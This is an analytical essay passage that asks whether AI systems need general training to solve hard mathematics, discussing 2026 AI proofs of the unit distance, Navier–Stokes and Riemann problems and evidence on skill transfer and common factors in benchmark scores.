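The best way to find out whether a prover needs general training would be to build it twice, once with that training and once without. Hubert and colleagues call AlphaProof's early training on code and text "an essential foundation", but they don't report a version without it. No experiment of this kind is known for a prover that can solve open problems. Two smaller experiments had opposite results.

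In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, trained language models on a library of tens of thousands of formal proofs. A model with no earlier training proved about 32% of the theorems they had held back for testing. A model of the same size that had first been trained on mathematical writing from the web proved about 43%. Training first on ordinary web pages also helped, but less.

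In 2025 Yuri Chervonyi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried something similar with AlphaGeometry's successor. They trained one network from random settings and another that had already learned from mathematical text. The second was better at first, but after enough training on synthetic geometry, the two networks predicted proofs equally well and solved about the same number of olympiad problems.

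The amount of practice material may explain the difference. The 2020 models had only a small library of formal proofs to train on, so anything they had learned elsewhere was valuable. For geometry, a program can generate as many theorems as training requires. This suggests that general training can substitute for practice in mathematics but isn't essential for a prover, although two experiments are too few to be sure.

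If so, the main obstacle to a purely mathematical prover is finding enough good statements to practise on. AlphaProof got its statements from people, through Gemini. Random statements in most areas of mathematics are trivial, hopeless or pointless, so one can't simply copy AlphaGeometry's method. In 2024 Gabriel Poesia and colleagues described Minimo, which starts with only axioms and a random network. It makes up its own conjectures, tries to prove them, and learns to propose harder ones as it improves. But it has only proved elementary facts about logic, arithmetic and groups.

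### Open questions that small networks settled

Networks with no general training have settled a few open questions, but by searching for examples and not by writing proofs. In 2021 the mathematician Adam Zsolt Wagner used small networks to look for counterexamples to conjectures about graphs, which are collections of points with lines joining some of them. One conjecture was that every connected graph with *n* ≥ 3 points satisfies

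λ + μ ≥ √(*n* − 1) + 1

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which points are joined, and μ is the largest number of lines that one can choose without any two sharing a point.

Wagner's network started with random settings and built graphs by deciding, for each pair of points, whether to join them. A program calculated λ + μ for each graph. The network learned to imitate the graphs with the lowest totals, built new ones, and repeated the process until it found a graph with 19 points that breaks the inequality. For another conjecture, the network's best attempts all fell short, but they had a clear pattern, which Wagner used to build a counterexample.

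In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which also started training from random settings, found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of 0s and 1s with 47 multiplications, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The previous record of 49 came from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969.

These networks worked only with graphs or tables of numbers, so a learned system can settle an open question without general ability. As with Pythagorean triples, one can object that few people had worked on Wagner's conjectures. The objection is weaker for AlphaTensor, because researchers had spent decades looking for faster ways to multiply small tables.

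A better reason not to expect the same method to prove the Riemann hypothesis is that it depends on a measure of progress. Wagner's network used λ + μ to measure how close it was to a counterexample, and AlphaTensor counted multiplications. Lean doesn't measure how close an unfinished proof is to success, so AlphaProof Nexus relies on a general-purpose model to rate its attempts.

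## The general-purpose models that solved famous problems in 2026

General-purpose models solved the most famous problems that AI settled in 2026. This proves that such models can be good enough for hard open problems, sometimes with expert help, but it doesn't prove that a purely mathematical system would have failed. The amount of help varied widely among the unit distance conjecture in May, the Navier–Stokes problem in September, the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

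### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, so that for any fixed exponent above 1, it is less than *n* raised to that exponent once *n* is large enough. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture.

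The best known arrangement was a square grid. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, the grid has about 2*n* pairs of points at that distance. Erdős found more by shrinking the grid. Two points that are *a* columns and *b* rows apart are √(*a*² + *b*²) units apart, so it helps to find a number that is a sum of two squares in many ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Allowing for order and direction, every point that isn't near the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance one unit, which gives about 8*n* pairs.

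Number theory explains why 65 works. One can treat each grid point as a *Gaussian integer*, a number *a* + *bi* where *i* is the square root of −1. In this system, the primes 5 and 13 are no longer prime:

5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*)

13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*)

Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a step of length √65. For instance, (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) is 4 + 7*i*, and (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) is 8 − *i*. There are four ways to choose the factors, and rotating each result by 90, 180 or 270 degrees brings the total to 16 steps.

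Each further prime that splits in this way, such as 17, doubles the number of steps. But the primes keep getting larger, and the grid has to be large enough to contain the longer steps. As a result, the number of pairs grows only as

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

for a constant *C*, and the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős's conjecture was that no arrangement could avoid this.

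The model avoided it by replacing the Gaussian integers with numbers from larger *number fields*, which are number systems made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions. These numbers can still serve as points in the plane, but in a large field a small prime can split into many factors instead of two. This gives many more ways to build steps of the same length without using large primes.

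This works for ever larger *n* only if there are infinitely many suitable fields. The proof gets them from infinite class field towers, which are sequences of number fields that each contain the one before. Golod–Shafarevich theory, which dates from 1964, shows that such infinite towers exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but were greatly surprised to find them connected to distances in the plane.

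The new arrangements have at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. A rough calculation suggests that, with an exponent this small, the new arrangements overtake the grid only when *n* has more than 10²⁰ digits, so a program like Wagner's, which builds examples and measures them, could not have found them.

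OpenAI says it used a new general-purpose model that was not trained specifically for mathematics, targeted at this problem, or given a separate program for searching through proof strategies. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, told Johnson that it had found the solution without human input (*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). People chose the problem and recognised that the answer was worth checking, but they don't seem to have supplied any of the mathematics. OpenAI's announcement gives no total for the computing used.

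Outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it and wrote a companion paper explaining it. One of them, Noga Alon, believed every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, so it was hard as well as open.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations break down. A proof of any one of four official statements wins the prize. Under statements A and B, a breakdown never happens, while under C and D, it can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

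OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its solution, a swirl of fluid spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin strand, speeding up as it shrinks while its total energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations become enormous, and they must cancel precisely enough to keep the outside force smooth.

The system used an internal model that OpenAI had been training since August 28 and described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. A program ran many copies of the model as agents and organized them into groups. Agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. This setup could be used for almost any kind of research.

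OpenAI's staff managed the search closely:

1. On September 1 they heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set agents to work on all the open ones.
2. They gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so that both possible answers had agents working on them.
3. They also posed easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, can break down even without an outside force.
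4. After this success, they moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to work from.
5. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

About 10,000 agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, sending 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing and checking a version of the proof in Lean.

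The rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who later proved the Riemann hypothesis. They had used Claude and Codex to prove that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had done the same with rougher forces.

Buckmaster found OpenAI's result suspicious because hardly anyone else was trying to solve Navier–Stokes with a smooth external force. He did not think a model given only the problem statement would choose this route within days. He says OpenAI first told him its model had received nothing else, and that he learned only during the conversation how much a team of people had steered it. He had also put drafts of his work into Codex. Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* that Buckmaster asked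 whether OpenAI had trained the model on these drafts, but said he didn't know and did not accuse the company of it.

OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the unpublished work, and that the two sets of proofs were very different. It also said it had offered a joint announcement that would recognise Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority. At first the company could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. Awan concludes that there is no basis for saying that OpenAI copied the work.

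Even if OpenAI is right about all of this, the rumour helped. Mathematicians working on an open problem usually don't know whether anyone can solve it with the tools available, and the rumour gave OpenAI's staff a reason to think that someone just had. Their choice to put some agents on statements C and D was a smaller hint, because both had been in the official wording since 2000.

### The October release

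On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds more results from its internal model. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives no total, and reports give different ones, partly because they count different things. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The 722 in the headline is the number of papers, and many problems have more than one paper. Quanta Magazine put the number of results at 377.

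According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solve special cases of another 27%. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the research problems it was given. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal.

People did much less to produce these results than they did in the Navier–Stokes effort. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this used 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as many tokens.

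Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs. One of these proofs answers a version of a question David Hilbert asked in 1900. It shows that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. To extend that result to fractions, they had looked for a simple enough way to pick out the whole numbers from the fractions, but had not found one. The model's proof does not need one, and relies on two other results from the same release.

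The collection also includes a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Under the full Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours.

By October 10, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. It published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't see how much guidance the other prompts contained.

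### The Riemann hypothesis

According to Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026), Alpöge worked with an unreleased version of Claude, a general-purpose model. Alpöge's published timeline starts with one of OpenAI's October 6 results and ends with the finished proof on November 16.

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a simpler version of the hypothesis, about equations in finite number systems. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that is zero with high multiplicity at every solution, as (*x* − 3)¹⁰ is zero ten times over at *x* = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero ten times over at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

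Multiplicity is hard to define for the ordinary whole numbers, because mathematicians normally detect a repeated zero by taking derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of *theta lifts*, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift takes the place of a repeated zero.

In his statement, much of which Zvi reproduces, Alpöge says he thought of combining two very different ideas that both appeared in a simplified "toy" version of the problem. He then steered the work towards the right counterpart of that toy version in the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him and surprised him dozens of times. He was surprised, for example, by the length of the chain Claude suggested, which was about √*X* lifts for a sum over the prime powers up to *X*, or about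 a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million.

In his statement, Alpöge writes that ideas from the toy version "led us" to look at chains of theta lifts, and he credits only the length of the chain to Claude alone. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reads the statement more broadly, as crediting Claude with the whole idea of imitating multiplicity with a chain. But Alpöge also says he has little mastery of this kind of mathematics and that his vague intuitions worked out because of Claude's technical skill.

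By Alpöge's account, he chose the overall approach, he and Claude developed the central construction together, and Claude did most of the work of turning it into a proof. He works for the company that sells Claude, which might lead him to give it too much credit. But few mathematicians would give away credit for the key step in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The proof consists of 175,187 files containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, but its length is a poor guide to its difficulty. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of a written version as 60,000 pages. Alpöge originally said it was more than 250,000, but later admitted that this was a joke. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that within ten days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17 million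 lines to about 300,000. Since 98% of the lines were unnecessary, the original line count is weak evidence of extraordinary long-range planning.

| | Model | What people did during the search | Computing effort | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | General-purpose OpenAI model | Nothing, according to OpenAI | No total given | Mathematicians read the proof |
| Navier–Stokes | Newer OpenAI model, about 10,000 agents | Divided up the work, moved agents and passed ideas between groups | 130 billion tokens, millions of dollars | Lean |
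| October release | The same internal model, usually one agent | Usually nothing after the first prompt | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Lean for 42% |
| Riemann | Unreleased version of Claude | Chose the approach and guided the early steps | About six weeks of work, no total given | Lean |

### Lean's part in discovery and in checking

In most of these cases, Lean mainly served to check proofs that the models had already found. OpenAI's agents had their Navier–Stokes proof before GPT-6 Astra began the Lean version. People checked the unit distance proof without Lean, and more than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof when OpenAI released them. In August, Claude found and wrote up its earlier result about the zeros of the zeta function, and Anthropic describes the Lean version as a later project with a member of staff.

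A program like AlphaProof searches through Lean steps much as a chess program searches through moves. The general-purpose models behind these results seem to have done much of their thinking in ordinary mathematical language, where nothing checks each step automatically. So the fixed rules and instant feedback that made chess so suitable for machines seem to have mattered less in finding the proofs than one might have expected. They may have mattered earlier, during the models' training, if the companies had them practise on proofs that Lean could score.

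The Riemann proof is the most likely exception. Alpöge couldn't judge all of Claude's later steps himself, and a long argument can easily go wrong. If each of the 819,000 theorems and lemmas had a 1-in-100,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance that all were right would be about 1 in 3,600. Checking each part in Lean would have stopped Claude from building on false results. Alpöge's account doesn't establish how much they did this, but they probably didn't leave all the checking until the end.

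On the day Alpöge announced his result, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 false statements, and that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

Mathlib supplied the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis and many proved results. The Lean and Mathlib communities say that Alpöge's files depend directly on nothing else, so the files must contain proofs of everything the argument needs that Mathlib lacks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that one of the independent checks covered nearly 1.5 million separate definitions and results on which the main theorems depend, and found no errors. People built Mathlib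 over many years, so even the most independent AI proof in Lean relies on human work, as any human proof does.

A Lean check also verifies only the formal proof, not the written proof that accompanies it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, but anyone who wants to know how the agents originally argued has to study the written proof separately.

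Mathematicians have also begun to use Lean to establish who proved a theorem first. Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that a Lean proof now works as a time-stamp, because it lets people claim a theorem before they have explained it properly. Buckmaster held back one result because its Lean version wasn't finished. This use of Lean helps explain why it features so prominently in the announcements, though it has nothing to do with finding proofs.

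### Whether people supplied the hard part

A critic can object that the Riemann proof is weak evidence of what AI can do, because a gifted mathematician guided the work. Alpöge had hoped to work on the hypothesis since he was a student, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. Torres reports that Quanta Magazine contrasts his months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which needed only one prompt. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, says that the rules of its prize date from before AI and that the institute hasn't decided whether to award it for the proof.

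The objection is a good one for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge chose the approach, and that is a large part of solving a problem. In August, Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis and produced its result about the zeros only as a by-product. By November it had Alpöge's guidance, but it also had OpenAI's October result to build on, and Alpöge may have been using a better version of the model, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to him.

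But the objection doesn't apply to the unit distance conjecture. Nobody suggested number fields to the model, and the leading experts on the problem were surprised that they could help. If the hard part was linking the two subjects, the model did that part itself. The unit distance conjecture was probably easier than the Riemann hypothesis, as the critic could reply, but generations of specialists had failed to solve it, which is enough to make it hard in the sense used in the generality claim.

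For Navier–Stokes, the staff gave a different kind of guidance. They decided which problems should get more agents and which of the agents' ideas to share. AlphaProof Nexus already does some of this automatically, so the staff probably didn't contribute anything a machine couldn't have, although they may well have saved a lot of time and money.

People chose the problems in all four cases. Bubeck told Johnson that the models were weak at understanding why they were doing what they were doing, and that they "don't have broader agendas". But the generality claim is about reaching goals, not choosing them, and the unit distance result shows that a model can reach a difficult goal without a broader agenda.

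The objection doesn't clearly help either side. If Alpöge supplied the planning and the abstractions, then a person with general problem-solving ability helped solve the problem, as the generality claim predicts. The Riemann proof would then not be evidence that Claude had these abilities or that a machine could do without them. Anyone using the case for or against the claim first has to show that Claude did the parts that matter.

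### Why success does not show need

Nearly all the systems with enough computing power to attempt the most famous problems were general-purpose models, so it isn't surprising that one of them succeeded first. Its success doesn't show that solving these problems requires general problem-solving ability.

The companies have commercial reasons to build general-purpose models, whether or not mathematics requires them. OpenAI wrote that the abilities behind the unit distance result would also be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine, and that they were part of its path towards automated research. Given these aims, it would have trained a general-purpose model even if a specialised one could have solved the same problems more cheaply.

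A simple calculation shows how little the evidence can change one's mind. Suppose that somebody starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that hard open problems require general ability. If they do, a general-purpose model is certain to be first to solve one. If they don't, a general-purpose model might still have a 90% chance of being first, because so much more money goes into building them. On learning that a general-purpose model was first, this person should raise the probability to

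0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9)

or about 53%. If the second figure were 50% instead of 90%, the answer would be 67%. The calculation depends on a guess about how well narrow systems would have done, and nobody has good evidence for that guess.

The same two companies produced the results in all four cases with closely related models, so whatever explains one success probably explains the rest. Repeating the calculation for each case would also be a mistake, because it would treat the cases as independent.

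People can also be too quick to treat originality as a sign of generality. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played in the 2016 match where it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts had not expected a machine to play anything so creative. But AlphaGo could only play Go, so the comparison favours the narrow reply if it favours either side.

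A better test is which abilities the models used. The unit distance proof used only mathematical ideas and required no knowledge of people, places or physical objects. As far as experts can yet tell, the same is true of the Riemann proof. A model trained on every mathematical paper and nothing else would have been exposed to the same ideas, although it might have been worse at reasoning with them.

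The Navier–Stokes agents used a wider range of abilities. They read documents, ran code and exchanged millions of messages, and the system merged the findings of different groups. A purely mathematical model might struggle to organise such a large team. But single agents produced most of the October results in a few hours, which suggests that a team isn't always necessary.

McBurnett reports that Axiom, a company that works only on mathematics, extended the method of the Riemann proof to whole families of number fields within ten days, assuming three published theorems that nobody had yet proved in Lean. This is weak evidence for the narrow reply, because it is unclear how Axiom trained its models. Axiom also started from an argument that Alpöge and Claude had already found, and following a new method is usually much easier than discovering it.

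## How far strength in mathematics extends to other work

Premise 2 is that a system able to search, abstract and plan in mathematics can do the same in any domain, or can easily learn to. People and AI models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at other mental work too. But this may be because some advantages, such as an able brain or a large training budget, help with both. A machine trained only on mathematics might not have those advantages.

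### Chess lessons and mathematics lessons

According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the general factor *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on intelligence tests, and it helps predict how well they do at school and at work. Psychologists most often treat *g* as a cause of the scores. Others treat it as a summary of them, as a price index summarizes prices without causing them. Godfrey Thomson proposed a theory of this second kind in 1916 (discussed in Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). He argued that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores on two tests are correlated because the tests share some of these abilities. If so, a machine could have every small ability that mathematics uses and lack most of the others.

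Chess is a well-studied example of a demanding skill that might improve other skills. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled many studies and found that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of overall mental ability, which puts the average player above about 69% of non-players. Stronger players also tend to score higher than weaker ones. Either chess improves mental ability, or people with higher mental ability are more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

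Researchers have tested the effects of learning chess by teaching it to some children and not to others. The children who learned chess did better afterwards by 0.34 standard deviations on average, and by 0.38 in mathematics. But in all but one of these experiments, the comparison group had no new activity, and a new activity can raise scores just because it is exciting or because people expect it to help. In the one experiment where the comparison group also had a new activity, the benefit of chess was only 0.10. There is more evidence on music lessons, and it shows a similar pattern. Their benefit was 0.25 when the comparison group did nothing new, and 0.03 when it had another activity.

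*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined reviews of training in chess, music, video games and memory tasks. Memory training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but none of the training improved unrelated skills once the researchers allowed for placebo effects and the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give the corrected effect of chess as 0.01 standard deviations. That figure comes from only three samples of children, so the conclusion about chess relies partly on similar results for other kinds of training.

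Sala and Gobet's explanation is that chess experts rely heavily on knowledge of tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces. This knowledge is of no use outside chess.

*Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) tested whether studying mathematics improves general reasoning by following students in England through the first year of optional advanced courses. Of the students who took the tests both times, 44 were studying mathematics and 38 were studying English literature without mathematics. One test consisted of abstract visual puzzles that psychologists use to measure general ability. The mathematics students were already ahead at the start, averaging 9.6 out of 18 against 6.9. By the end of the year the averages were 10.6 and 7.3, and chance could easily have produced the difference between the two gains.

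The mathematics students did change more in how they reasoned about "if" statements, although their course didn't teach this. Suppose a rule says that if a card has a T on it, it also has a 7. Logicians count the rule as true of any card without a T. The mathematics students moved towards treating the rule as irrelevant to such cards. So a year of mathematics seems to have affected a closely related kind of reasoning, but not quite in the way logicians would recommend. The students had chosen their own subjects, so something other than the lessons might explain the change.

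*Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* (Cresswell and Speelman, 2020) reports that, among people ranging from students to professors, those with more mathematical training generally solved more of 11 reasoning tasks. But the study compared different people at one time, so the difference may have arisen because better reasoners stayed in mathematics longer.

The human evidence therefore supports only part of premise 2. It is reasonable to expect a strong mathematician to be good at other mental work, but doing mathematics is probably not the main reason. These studies remove one of the usual reasons for expecting transfer in machines, but they can't rule it out, because machines can practise on millions of problems and may learn quite differently.

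### One factor in the scores of AI models

Researchers have looked for a common factor in AI models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. A simple case shows what the results mean. If every pair among *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the largest share of the variation that a single component can explain is

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

The share is 8% if the 12 benchmarks are unrelated, and with a correlation of 0.45 it is 50%, which is typical of human tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks. The formula gives 81% for that correlation, close to the 79% Zhu obtained from the actual scores.

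In an early large study of this kind, published in 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that one factor explained about 66% of the variation, as Krakauer reports. They preferred to call it general achievement rather than general intelligence, because they found little evidence of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, put the share at about half. More recent estimates are mostly higher. They include those in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and those of Krakauer and Zhu.

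| Analysis | Scores used | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 models, 12 tests | About 66% |
| Epoch AI (2025) | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A large collection of model responses | Almost 70% |
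| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 versions of models, 12 benchmarks | 79% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used different methods and different models. But they all suggest that a general-purpose model that does well on one kind of test will probably do well on others, including mathematics. In Epoch AI's analysis, competition problems and the easier levels of FrontierMath had about as much weight in the common component as programming and science questions. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a typical correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds.

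Zhu's study is the most useful for predicting performance at work. Four of its 12 benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step jobs with software tools, including GDPval, which consists of tasks that professionals are paid to do. Zhu expected these four to form a separate factor, but they did not under the rule chosen in advance. A model's average score on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its score on a work benchmark. Those 11 included the other three work benchmarks, so the figure doesn't show how well academic tests alone would have predicted the scores.

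### Why abilities rise together

Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which increases the correlation between any two benchmarks that cover a long period. Similarly, children with bigger feet tend to know more words, because both foot size and vocabulary grow with age.

Zhu estimated that a model's release date explained about half of the variation in its score on the common factor. When Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 75% to 60%. The sample was too small to measure the fall accurately, and the data are consistent with no fall or one twice as large.

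Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in an earlier collection of scores seemed to be mostly a proxy for the number of parameters in each model. According to Zhu, Kearns's adjustment for size reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation could partly reflect differences in the quality of the training data.

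A factor of this kind can appear even if no ability helps with any other. Suppose every company spends half its training budget on mathematics and half on bookkeeping, and practice at one does nothing for the other. Models from richer companies will be better at both, so a statistician will find a single strong factor. But if a company then spent its whole budget on mathematics, its model would be unable to do bookkeeping.

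One explanation of the common factor, which Epoch AI calls "contingent", is that developers improve each ability separately, and work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. The "deep" explanation is that one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores look roughly the same under either explanation.

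Epoch AI's best statistical clue was a second, much weaker component. Models at one end of it were good at using computers and completing office tasks, but relatively bad at interpreting images and at the hardest mathematics. The five most extreme models at that end were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was at the opposite end. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and exceptional mathematical ability had not followed automatically, which Epoch AI considered slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis about a year later, so the weakness did not last, but this doesn't show whether Anthropic had to train Claude specifically to overcome it.

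Krakauer looked for signs that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began training models to reason at length. The second figure comes from four models, so it could easily be due to chance. Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still had a dominant factor, but the sample mixed models of different ages, which tends to strengthen such a factor.

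None of these analyses can establish how training on mathematics affects a model's other abilities. They also concern language models trained on a wide range of material, so they are a poor guide to a machine that learned only mathematics. AlphaProof's network could solve hard olympiad problems but could not attempt the office work in GDPval. Adding it to a sample of several hundred models would hardly change the common factor, but using that factor to predict its ability at office work would greatly overestimate it.

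### How long a task models can complete

A high correlation can also hide large gaps between abilities. Even if every model is 50 times better at mathematics than at using a web browser, the two abilities may be perfectly correlated. Finding such gaps requires a scale that works for different kinds of task.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, uses the time that a task takes a skilled person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. The AI usually works much faster than the person, so the horizon measures how difficult the task is and not how long the AI can keep going. METR assumes that the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are

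*e*^(β × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*))

where *h* is the model's horizon, *t* is the length of the task, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's main set of tasks, β averages about 0.6. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then complete about 77% of 25-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute ones.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies this method to nine benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on competition mathematics, science questions and programming. Their horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If a model could solve mathematics problems that take a person 100 minutes, it could therefore complete only on-screen tasks that take a person one to two and a half minutes.

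On one of the computer-use benchmarks, misplaced mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its creators examined. Someone who accepts premise 2 could say that those models chose the right actions but perceived the screen too poorly to click in the right place. METR doubts that this is the whole explanation, because models also did badly on another benchmark that let them read the underlying structure of each web page.

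The gap between mathematics and other work may be mostly a delay. Horizons for computer use were about two years behind those for mathematics and programming, but were doubling about as fast. Self-driving cars were improving much more slowly, with Tesla's system taking about 20 months to double its performance, while horizons on competition mathematics doubled in about three months.

One of the researchers behind the original measurements repeats in an update (METR, 2026) that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, warns that the current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it is not much use for comparing the models that solved famous problems that autumn.

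The comparisons probably make AI look more broadly capable than it is. Researchers prefer tasks that a program can grade, and companies can train models on the same kinds of task. METR notes that the benchmarks barely cover the main skills of management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid jobs in the United States. Even in software, models did much worse when METR judged the overall quality of their work instead of just running automatic tests.

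### Mathematics and ordinary jobs in late 2026

The same contrast persisted after AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), Patel called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence because it could solve such problems but couldn't be his video editor. This is slightly inaccurate, since OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with a stronger unreleased model, but GPT-6 Astra had settled several important Erdős conjectures, so his point stands. Patel also said GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3, released in 2020, at basically everything.

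Writing is another mixed case. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 interview with the creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel says he often prefers a language model's explanation of a familiar idea to a human expert's. But he also says that when Andy Matuschak and a collaborator tried to get models to write good flashcards, the results were poor, even after they gave the models long instructions and trained some with reinforcement learning. Patel thinks this is because the writer of a flashcard has to imagine what somebody will be thinking when they see it three months later.

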